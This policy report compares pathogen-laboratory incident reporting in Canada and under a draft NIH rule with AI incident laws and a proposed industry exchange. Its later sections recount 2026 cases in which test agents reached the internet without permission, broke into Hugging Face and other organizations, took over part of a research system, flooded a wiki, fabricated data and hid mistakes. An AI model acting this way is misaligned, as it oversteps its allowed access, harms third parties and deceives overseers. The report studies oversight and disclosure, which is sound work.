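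Parliament lowered the threshold for reporting at the same time. Laboratories used to report when the facts suggested that an incident had probably occurred, but now they must report once it is a credible possibility, even before anyone has confirmed an exposure. Reportable incidents include a needlestick with an influenza virus culture and a respirator failure during work with an airborne pathogen. A laboratory need not report a brief safety cabinet alarm if the airflow recovers and nobody was doing work that creates a fine spray. The agency advises laboratories to report if they are unsure.

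The lower threshold is meant to "prevent underreporting of potentially dangerous incidents," according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026). Laboratories must now report more doubtful events, but the new exception for recklessness could discourage reporting, because a worker who took a shortcut has slightly less assurance that the report will be kept out of court.

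Since November 2021, laboratories have also been able to report some incidents that the law does not cover, such as exposure to a patient's unprocessed blood. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* counts 213 of these reports, including 139 about exposures. Dangerous pathogens from risk group 3 accounted for a larger share of these reports than of the compulsory ones, partly because staff who test samples often don't yet know what is in them. The voluntary reports describe exposures, releases and losses, and Canada has no comparable national collection of near misses.

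### What the Canadian figures show

Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), who work at the agency, report in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* that it received 185 incident reports in 2024. Of these, 102 concerned exposures. The agency ruled out 31 and confirmed 71, which affected 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected ones.

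| Year | Active licenses | Confirmed exposures | Exposures per 1,000 licenses | Suspected or confirmed infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 51.5 | 3 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 46.4 | 6 |
| 2018 | 985 | 94 | 95.4 | 6 |
| 2019 | 996 | 67 | 67.3 | 5 |
| 2020 | 999 | 40 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 45 | 43.8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 40 | 38.2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 65 | 61.5 | 5 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 67.5 | 3 |

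The rate in 2024 was higher than the average of 55.5 for the previous eight years, but the difference could be due to chance. Tran and colleagues suggest that the rise since 2022 partly reflects the return to normal work after the pandemic, and that the agency's webinars, courses and inspections may have led laboratories to report more. The rise seems to have continued. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Exposure Incident Trends in the Public Health Sector* gives a total of 573 compulsory exposure reports by the end of September 2025. If the agency counted them in the same way, that is 66 more than at the end of 2024, nine months earlier.

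Laboratories must follow up each exposure report by explaining the causes and what they have done about them. In 2024 they cited human factors, such as a slip or a skipped step, in 62 percent of confirmed exposures and problems with written procedures in 38 percent. These figures depend partly on the questions the agency asks. In March 2018 it added questions with examples of human factors to the form. Human factors then rose from 13 percent of all causes cited in 2017 to 22 percent in 2018, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*.

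Even without names, the reports contain lessons that other laboratories can use. Many of the 2024 exposures happened when staff examined cultures on an open bench without knowing the cultures contained a dangerous organism. *Neisseria meningitidis* was the pathogen involved most often. Tran and colleagues recommend using protective cabinets more often, which CDC had urged for the same bacterium about two decades earlier.

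The published figures are much less useful for holding anyone to account, because readers can compare hospitals with universities but cannot find out which hospital had an accident. A laboratory's neighbors therefore have to trust the agency's inspectors.

Comparisons between sectors are also hard to interpret. Private companies held half of all licenses in 2024 but reported only six exposures, or 11.5 per 1,000 licenses, compared with 157 for hospitals and 262 for government public health laboratories. Many companies may do safer work or employ few people under each license, but the agency does not collect worker numbers, so it cannot distinguish low risk from reluctance to report. The companies' six incidents affected an average of four people each, compared with 2.4 in hospitals. Perhaps companies report only the incidents that many people know about, though six cases are too few to tell.

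### Signs of missing incidents in Canada

Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) say that the scale of underreporting "cannot be estimated," but their data give some indication of it. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* counted 1,058 people affected by exposures from 2016 to 2024. Thirty-six of them, or four a year, had a confirmed or suspected infection, or antibodies that suggested one. In Belgium, which has less than a third of Canada's population, the surveys found about seven infections a year that respondents could prove came from the laboratory.

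Canada's law does not cover infections from unprocessed samples, and Canadian laboratories may also be safer. Still, many Canadian laboratory infections are probably never reported to the agency.

The routes of exposure suggest that unnoticed incidents are part of the problem. Laboratories recorded 663 people as having inhaled a pathogen, six of whom were in the infected group, but only 12 as having swallowed one, seven of whom were infected. This roughly 60-fold difference in infection rates probably reflects how exposures are detected more than how dangerous each route is. A laboratory may report an inhalation as soon as it discovers that someone opened a plate of *Brucella* on the bench, and include colleagues who were nearby. When someone swallows bacteria, usually nobody notices until the person falls ill.

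Some reports also arrive very late, including one laboratory's report of a 2018 exposure more than five years afterward. The agency's count of 2019 exposures rose from 61 in data extracted in August 2023 to 67 in the later report, though corrections may explain part of the increase. The agency extracted the 2024 data on January 10, 2025, so the count for that year will probably grow too. The longest delay recorded for 2024 was 57 days, but this is weak evidence that laboratories are reporting faster, because very late reports could not have arrived yet.

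### Which American incidents would go online

Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings. Before then, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, anyone tracking accidents nationally would have had to request records from hundreds of institutions every few months, and some institutions stonewalled journalists and advocates.

The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would add separate incident reports. It would cover laboratory research with any organism that causes human disease, with toxins, and with genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. Every institution that receives NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, even projects that someone else pays for, and could lose its funding for breaking the rules.

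| Event | Who would receive the report | Would it go online? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection | NIH | Yes |
| Release that could endanger the community | NIH | Yes |
| Incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, including a potential release after an equipment failure, even if the backup worked | NIH | Yes |
| Exposure at level 2 that requires treatment for the particular pathogen | NIH | Yes |
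| Violation of the policy, such as work without the committee's approval | NIH | Yes |
| Less serious incident at level 1 or 2, such as an animal bite that needs only first aid | The institution's biosafety committee | Yes |
| Minor, properly cleaned spill of a low-risk agent | Generally nobody | No |
| Near miss or problem with a procedure | A new national data center, if the institution chooses | No |

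Institutions would have to notify NIH of the more serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them, and send a full report within 30 days. They would post the final report and NIH's response within 30 days of receiving that response. The draft requires NIH to respond in a "timely manner" but sets no deadline, so a slow review would delay publication. Institutions would post reports on less serious incidents within 30 days of their own review. All reports would stay online for at least five years.

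Under a rule requiring publication, Washington University would have had to notify NIH of the needle injury in its chikungunya case within a day or so of learning about it, and residents of St. Louis might have read the report within months instead of six years later. But the university could not have reported anything until the student mentioned her accident, and the prospect of an online report is unlikely to have encouraged her to do so.

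The rule for level 3 laboratories would also leave less to the institution's judgment. Under the draft, the University of Wisconsin–Madison would probably have had to report its loose breathing hose to NIH whether or not it thought the researcher had been exposed.

However, the policy would apply only to research. A hospital laboratory that tests patients' samples would still not have to report to NIH. In Canada, 56 percent of the people affected by exposures from 2016 to 2024 worked in the hospital sector, so the US would probably miss many incidents like those Canada records.

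### What the reports would contain

Institutions can currently report an incident in any format, according to a comparison of the old and new rules by NIH (2026). The draft would require a standard template. In the version that NIH (2026) published for comment, an institution must give its name, the date, the biosafety level, and the pathogen's full name and strain. It must also write a narrative covering what happened and when, what people did to limit the harm, their training and protective equipment, and any departure from approved procedures. NIH wants the narrative in lay language as far as possible.

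The last part of the template covers the root cause and the corrective actions. If the institution has not yet made a correction, it must say when it will. This part could be the most useful to other laboratories, and it gives outsiders something to check. But a university could complete it by blaming a student's lapse of concentration and promising more training, while leaving a badly designed procedure in place. NIH could ask for more information or further action, but the value of thousands of such reports would depend on whether its staff had time to question weak explanations.

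The template requires the name of the principal investigator. It identifies everyone else only by position, such as "graduate student," and excludes building names and room numbers. Institutions may redact trade secrets, private information and details that would directly compromise security, but not information that is already widely available, such as the investigator's name, grant numbers or the pathogens the laboratory is known to study.

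The investigator's responsibility for training and supervision is a good reason to name them. But the name also makes the other people involved easier to identify. Many university laboratories list their members online, so the description "graduate student" may fit only two or three people. The report would also describe that person's training and any illness or treatment.

The investigator is also responsible for reporting incidents. A scientist who expects to see their name online beside an accident has more reason to discourage reports than one whose accidents go into a government file. In the earlier decision model, posting worsens the consequences of reporting but does little to help anyone discover incidents that workers conceal. The threat to an institution's funding does worsen the consequences of being caught, so the policy might make universities more willing to pass on reports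 but laboratory workers less willing to file them.

The draft policy is less clear about select agents. The program that regulates them publishes only annual totals, so an institution that posted a select agent accident under NIH's rules would reveal much of what federal law requires CDC to keep secret. But the draft also lets research that another agency regulates proceed under that agency's oversight, so institutions might not post all of these accidents online.

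### The proposed center for near misses

The draft would add a confidential channel for near misses. NIH would establish a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center to collect data on incidents and near misses, remove identifying details and analyze the data. An outside body would run the center for the government as a federally funded research and development center. Institutions could voluntarily send it confidential reports of near misses, secondary failures and problems with procedures. NIH promises not to use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the event led to an infection or a release into the environment.

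This is the closest a US agency has come to offering laboratories an equivalent of ASRS. Institutions could describe harmless mistakes confidentially instead of posting them under their own names, while serious incidents would be made public, as in aviation. NIH would also publish an annual summary of incidents to show trends, as Canada does.

However, the draft differs from the aviation system in important ways. It invites reports from institutions, whereas pilots write to NASA themselves and GAO's 2010 design would have let any laboratory worker report directly. A technician who fears a supervisor would get no help from a channel the institution controls. NIH's promise also binds only NIH, not employers or other regulators, and the draft does not exempt the center's files from public records requests or court orders.

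The exception for infections could discourage early reports. A pilot usually knows by the end of a flight whether there has been an accident, but the researcher at Texas A&M fell ill more than six weeks after she was exposed to *Brucella*. If a university reported a splash that looked harmless and the worker later became infected, the university would lose the protection. Cautious institutions might therefore wait weeks to report, or not report at all.

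The boundary between the public and confidential channels is also vague, because the draft defines neither "incident" nor "near miss." Suppose a tube breaks in a level 2 lab and nobody needs treatment. If the institution calls this an incident, its biosafety committee has to review it and post a report. If the institution calls it a near miss, it can send a confidential report or none. An institution that wanted fewer incidents on its website would have a reason to choose the second label.

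### What NIH heard before the draft

NIH consulted safety professionals and advocates in early 2026, before it published the draft, so their comments were about what they wanted from a new policy, not about the draft itself.

Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, asked for "full transparency" about incidents that institutions report. According to a meeting summary by NIH (2026), its representatives also wanted public involvement to be central to the policy and asked for the policy to become law. A law would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than a funding condition.

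University safety staff raised different concerns at a February meeting of the Campus Safety, Health and Environmental Management Association, which NIH (2026) summarized. Participants said that anonymous reporting would encourage people to come forward by making the process non-punitive, and they asked for an online portal and rules that matched the risk of an incident. Staff from universities with large research programs suggested letting biosafety committees decide which incidents were important enough to report to NIH. That would reduce paperwork but also give institutions back the discretion that critics distrust.

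ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, likewise wanted NIH to base reporting requirements on risk. It wrote in its letter that reporting minimal-risk exposures to NIH was burdensome and might add little, since institutions could deal with them locally. It also supported transparency and learning from incidents. Its members' comments varied more. One saw no need for a law like Canada's but wanted someone to find out whether incidents go unreported at different institutions. Another wanted NIH to consider laboratories' safety records when awarding grants. A third predicted the "weaponization of biosafety policies to discredit science."

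State and local public health laboratories urged NIH to use the incident reports it already received to decide how much oversight different kinds of research need, according to a summary by NIH (2026).

The draft gives Biosafety Now much of the openness it asked for. It also separates serious from minor incidents, as safety professionals wanted. Institutions would no longer have to report minor incidents, such as a mouse bite, to NIH, but they would have to post both kinds publicly. The draft does not provide for anonymous reports from workers, although institutions could set up their own system for them.

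NIH accepted comments on the draft until October 19, 2026, and proposed that the policy take effect six months after it published the final version. Institutions would therefore not have to post incident reports before April 2027, and any evidence about the effects of posting would come later.

### How to tell whether posting changes reporting

A fair test of whether posting discourages reporting would count only incidents that institutions had to report both before and after the change, such as overt exposures to recombinant viruses at level 3. The total number of reports could rise even if posting made people afraid to report, because the draft would extend the rules to new kinds of research at the same time.

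Researchers would also need a record that does not depend on people's willingness to file incident reports. Occupational health clinics could supply yearly totals, without names, of laboratory workers treated after needlesticks and other exposures. Posting would probably have discouraged reporting if reports fell while treatments stayed level, and encouraged it if reports rose relative to treatments. In Canada, 88 percent of affected people received first aid, a consultation or some other care, so clinic records could cover a large share of the exposures that laboratories know about. A worker who was frightened enough might avoid the clinic too, but anonymous surveys like the Belgian ones, run before the policy and again two years later, could detect this.

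Other changes might affect all laboratories at once, so a comparison group would help. Posting should make less difference to universities that already publish incident reports or release them on request than to those that have never done either. If reporting fell only where publication was new, publicity would be a likely cause. NIH could run a better test by letting randomly chosen institutions start posting a year later than the rest, with all other rules the same.

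The mix of reports would also be useful evidence. People who feared publicity would probably stop reporting minor incidents first, since infections are harder to hide. Infections would then make up a growing share of reports even if laboratories were no more dangerous than before. If minor incidents disappeared from institutions' websites while the confidential center received more near misses, some institutions might be relabeling minor incidents as near misses.

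Canada can already start to test its lower reporting threshold. In 2024 the agency ruled out 30 percent of exposure reports, either because nobody had been exposed or because the law did not cover the event. If it rules out most of the additional reports after March 2026, the old threshold missed few relevant exposures. A lasting rise in confirmed exposures, especially at the companies that have reported few, would suggest that laboratories had been leaving out real incidents.

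## Incident reporting by AI developers

Canadian laboratories must now report an incident once exposure is a credible possibility. Companies that develop the most advanced AI models have much more freedom not to report incidents. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others to use. Nobody was injured, and according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI arguably had no duty under state law to report the incident. Within weeks, a group of technology companies proposed a reporting system modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), as members of Congress had proposed for laboratories in 2008.

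### What developers must report

California's reporting law has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models," meaning general-purpose models that a developer has trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
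- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model materially contributes to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

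Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report under this law before anyone is harmed. They would not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless it led to an injury.

Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It need not explain the cause or the remedy, as a report using NIH's draft template for laboratories must.

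The section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts these reports from California's public records act, so the public cannot request them. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Each year the office must also send the legislature and governor a summary with "anonymized and aggregated information." The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the law's first year will end before any official count of incidents is due.

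New York copied California's definition of an incident but shortened the deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to IRMI, it exempts reports from public records requests, and its first annual summary is due in 2028. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the state's new AI office may write rules requiring more information after an incident, which could make up for the reports being short.

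A law in Illinois has the same starting date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also sets a 72-hour deadline, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harms. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The act sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the EU's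 AI Office without undue delay. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets similar deadlines and adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

| | California | New York | EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
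| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Harmless events | Only deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Same as California | Generally not, though the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Regular summary | Annual, without names, from 2027 | Annual, without names, from 2028 | None specified |

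All these rules resemble Canada's system for laboratories more than ASRS. Companies must report, and the reports are kept confidential, but the rules don't guarantee leniency and mostly don't cover near misses.

### Who disclosed what in 2026

The disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in was the first of several about AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main competitors.

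| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| July 19–21 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate; it traces the break-in to its own models, tells Hugging Face and makes its role public |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three break-ins by its models, the earliest from April |
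| July 27 | Anthropic notifies the affected organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes an account |
| August 4 | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports an incident from its own testing of a Claude model |
| August | Anthropic finds a fourth incident, from January |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a full report; two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, publish an independent one |
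| September 4 | Outside researchers reveal that OpenAI's agents had posted thousands of messages on a disused website |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges that it had not disclosed this |
| September 16 | OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting misbehavior by models, along with six more incidents |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the break-in. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI was unaware of it until Hugging Face told the company. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm and that it then contacted Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face, the victim, went public five days before OpenAI did. Cameron, in *When AI crosses the line*, writes that the incident surfaced because the victim found it first, and that nobody had said how many similar incidents had gone unreported.

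Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records. It began two days after the disclosure, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it was able to contact had not noticed anything. Without the search, these break-ins might never have been discovered.

One institution's account of its failure led another to find failures it had missed, which is what supporters of shared reporting hope for. The detail in OpenAI's account probably helped. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent was responsible, but OpenAI revealed that the agents had escaped from a developer's own tests, so other developers knew where to look. A confidential alert to all developers might have prompted the same search, but OpenAI would first have had to report the incident, and other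 companies would have felt less public pressure to check.

A careful search can still miss incidents. Anthropic didn't find its fourth case until August, seven months after it happened. It eventually scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A developer that has reported no incidents may not have searched as thoroughly.

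Outsiders also uncovered an incident that OpenAI had not made public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's editing history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. When it published the framework 11 days later, it also disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months, in which agents had, among other things, made up data and hidden their mistakes. As at Texas A&M, disclosure came after outsiders found written traces of something the institution had not made public. OpenAI had promised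 in August to keep sharing what it learned, so it might have published some of the six other incidents anyway, but the timing suggests that the exposure at least hastened their release.

Disclosure also brought criticism. Representative Greg Casar sent Anthropic a list of questions about the incidents it had made public, and it replied on August 24. In a follow-up letter, Casar called the reply insufficient, complaining that Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits. These are reasonable questions, and the public has no right to an answer when disclosure is voluntary. But Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting exposes companies that offer information to more scrutiny than those that don't, a bias also present in Edward Hammond's list of laboratory accidents.

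### Why the law might not have covered the break-in

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, checked the Hugging Face incident against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the four kinds of incident require an injury, a death or enormous damage, so only deception could apply. That part of the definition has three conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models got around restrictions in order to cheat on a test, but they may simply have used every means available without trying to hide it.
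2. This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, but it had not designed the test to see whether they would deceive it or attack a real company.
3. It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

OpenAI's full report in August somewhat strengthens the case for a duty to report. It describes models that communicated through unauthorized channels and gained control of part of the company's research systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that such models could allow a real loss of control. This is relevant to the condition about catastrophe, but it is debatable whether the models deceived anyone. The public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report in California,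 because the state does not have to release such reports.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer has to know too much before the duty to report applies. Working out whether a model was deceptive may take weeks of investigation, and one purpose of a report is to start that investigation. Canada's lower threshold for laboratories deals with a similar problem. Arnold and Llerena would similarly require a report when a model is deceptive, but also, even without deception, when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or shows that a safeguard has failed.

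They also want reports to contain much more, including answers to questions missing from California's form, such as how long the developer took to detect the break-in and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered both questions in August, when it disclosed the signs from late May, but it did so voluntarily, and another company might not.

The European definition also has a gap. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) notes that the posts on the German wiki did not qualify as a serious incident. The thousands of messages on the disused site did little damage, but they showed that OpenAI's agents were acting on other people's systems without anyone outside the company being told.

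### Collecting AI near misses

Shrishak (2023) argued in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* that developers and the organizations that use their systems need an incentive to report near misses, and that aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach could serve as a guide. Existing catalogs of AI incidents draw mainly on news stories, so they record harm that has already happened and received press coverage. Reports of near misses can also show what prevented harm.

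Events at OpenAI support this argument. An agent's unauthorized access to the internet in late May was a warning of the July break-in. The break-in came about six weeks later, roughly the same interval as between United's near miss outside Dulles Airport in 1974 and the TWA crash. An alert to other developers in early June might have led Anthropic to check its test environments nearly two months sooner. But the leaders who handled a related security problem at OpenAI in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated warnings and has since written clearer escalation rules. It does not mention fear of punishment, so a no-blame promise might not have helped.

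Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. Definitions of an AI incident also differ. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definition many policymakers use, counts only events that caused harm. People would still need to report incidents even with automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38 percent of incidents.

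The number of reports would be a serious problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. If each attempt counted as a near miss, developers could flood a national office with reports that nobody would read. A workable threshold might cover only cases in which a model got past a barrier that its developer believed was secure. This would include the internet access in May but not a model copying an answer it found in its test files.

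Developers would also need rules for counting incidents. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organization. The company could have reported either three incidents or six, and both counts would have been accurate. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeated failures should count once or many times as an open problem. Without a rule for this, summaries of AI incidents will be as hard to compare across companies as laboratory incident counts are across universities.

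Wei and Heim looked beyond aviation in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They break the design of a system into seven choices:

- what the system is for
- who sends reports and who receives them
- which kinds of event it covers
- whether harm must already have happened
- whether anyone enforces the duty to report
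- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

A government could adopt some features of ASRS without the others, though proposals to copy it tend to treat them as a package. For example, the government could copy ASRS's treatment of near misses while still requiring companies to report, or protect the names of employees but not those of companies.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

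On August 4, 2026, a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had more than 120 member organizations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. Hugging Face, Nvidia and three other technology companies helped write the draft.

Members would have to report when an AI system accesses someone else's systems without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorized. They would also report certain near misses and preserve records of what the agent did. The draft then sets these deadlines:

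1. Notify affected organizations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
2. Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
3. Publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
4. Provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a group that would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. The foundation, which supports open-source software, says the group would focus on learning rather than "blame or enforcement" and that no single company should control the findings.

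The draft would have covered both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access, and mostly mistook the real systems they attacked for part of the test. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so the incidents would have been reportable despite this misunderstanding. The deadlines look achievable, since Anthropic published an account of its three incidents four business days after identifying them.

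SAFE was still a proposal in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. That month the Linux Foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia to give it a more neutral home, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when SAFE was announced, so the exchange would initially have had no right to reports from the companies behind that summer's best-known incidents. Both companies back another Linux Foundation project, which coordinates repairs to vulnerable software, so they don't seem opposed to sharing security information in general.

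SAFE's supporters cite ASRS as the model, but the draft differs from it considerably. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software surrounding an agent, which can see everything the agent does, resembles an aircraft's flight recorder. But flight recorders matter most in public accident investigations, while ASRS relies on voluntary written reports. The Linux Foundation likewise describes ASRS as a system for responding to accidents, although ASRS leaves accidents to investigators.

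SAFE would therefore both receive confidential reports from companies about harmless events and handle serious break-ins that affect other people. Aviation keeps these two functions apart, and the Institute of Medicine recommended separating them in hospitals too. SAFE's plan for serious events includes a 30-day public report, but members would publish it only when appropriate, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. A company's lawyers could find such a constraint in almost any case.

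### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

A pilot who reports to ASRS describes his or her own mistake, and NASA protects the pilot. SAFE and the state incident laws are designed mainly to collect reports from companies, so an engineer who notices a failure has to persuade managers to report it, much as a laboratory worker would under NIH's draft policy.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain staff report dangers anonymously within the company, and bars retaliation against them for going to the state attorney general or a federal authority. But the danger must be specific, substantial and related to a catastrophe, unless the company has broken SB 53, so an engineer who saw an agent briefly reach the internet could not be sure of being protected. Outside firms that test models have no protection from retaliation under the law, according to the Institute for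 Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments provided by such a firm, and the firm's staff might have been the first to notice them.

Removing names also protects AI companies much less than it protects pilots. Only a few companies train the largest models, and each incident may involve a distinctive model or test. If California's first summary mentions a model that broke into another company's systems during a hacking test in July, readers will recognize OpenAI. Manheim suspected that level 4 laboratories have the same problem.

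This objection is weaker if the aim is to protect people rather than companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both named themselves in their accounts but did not name individual employees. Anthropic also withheld the names of the organizations its models had attacked. An exchange could likewise name the developer but not the engineer. For near misses, it could combine reports from developers with those from the many companies that use AI agents, and describe a fault that several of them share. SAFE's broad membership would help with this, although the most important developers are not currently members.

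Immunity is much harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. A pilot has a strong reason to fly carefully because they are aboard the plane. A developer whose model damages another company's systems does not bear most of the damage, and it may profit from testing models faster or with fewer safeguards. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, leniency could make such a company more willing to report an incident but less willing to pay to prevent one.

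It is also unclear what a government would waive. The FAA gives up a fine or suspension it could have imposed itself. The state AI laws penalize developers mainly for making false statements or failing to report or publish what the laws require, so a developer that reports an incident properly has already avoided much of the risk of a penalty. The larger threats may be lawsuits and lost customers. Promising to block lawsuits would hurt victims such as Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. A reader of Accascina's article in CircleID commented that lawmakers and voters would be hard to persuade after the summer's disclosures, and Accascina called this a very good point.

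A narrower protection could still help. Regulators could promise not to base penalties on reports of harmless events, and the law could keep the reports themselves out of court, as the 2005 act does for hospitals. Victims could still use logs and other evidence. SAFE's draft offers no such protection, and its backers expect companies to take part because the cybersecurity industry already shares information about threats. Companies may be willing to report attacks by outsiders, since they are the victims, but that is a less reliable guide to how they will behave when their own product carries out the attack.

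The same reader noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray off course whether or not its pilot files a report, but outsiders usually can't see what a model does inside a developer's computers. Developers therefore have less reason to report incidents, because concealed ones are less likely to be discovered. The 2026 cases partly support this. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and researchers found the wiki posts, but two organizations did not know that Anthropic's models had broken in. Outsiders are even less likely to discover an incident that never leaves the developer's network.

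AI developers have one advantage over laboratories: an agent's actions can leave a detailed log, while a laboratory splash that misses everyone leaves no trace. Anthropic was able to discover a January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts. OpenAI found that its monitoring system, had it been running on the tests involved, would have flagged the relevant activity more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. Inspectors could therefore see most near misses in AI if developers kept their logs and inspectors had a right to see them, but at present developers mostly decide who gets access.

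Accascina criticizes SAFE for having no equivalent of NASA. Governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers," and no international public body has a role. Developers might hesitate to confide in an exchange built by suppliers and competitors, and the public might doubt that it would publish embarrassing findings. Accascina wants lessons published by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions, and does not think the company involved should alone decide what is safe to release. These changes would also limit the vague exceptions to SAFE's 30-day rule.

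### Separate channels for staff, companies and outside researchers

These problems are easier to manage if no single system has to serve everyone. A government could require companies to report to it whenever a model accesses someone else's systems without authorization or defeats a safeguard meant to contain it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency. For less urgent matters they favor periodic reports, which METR and similar organizations say would save time and give companies less reason to rush assessments before releasing a model. They would also set minimum requirements for risk assessments, because a company that has to report only what its assessments reveal could otherwise skip the assessments.

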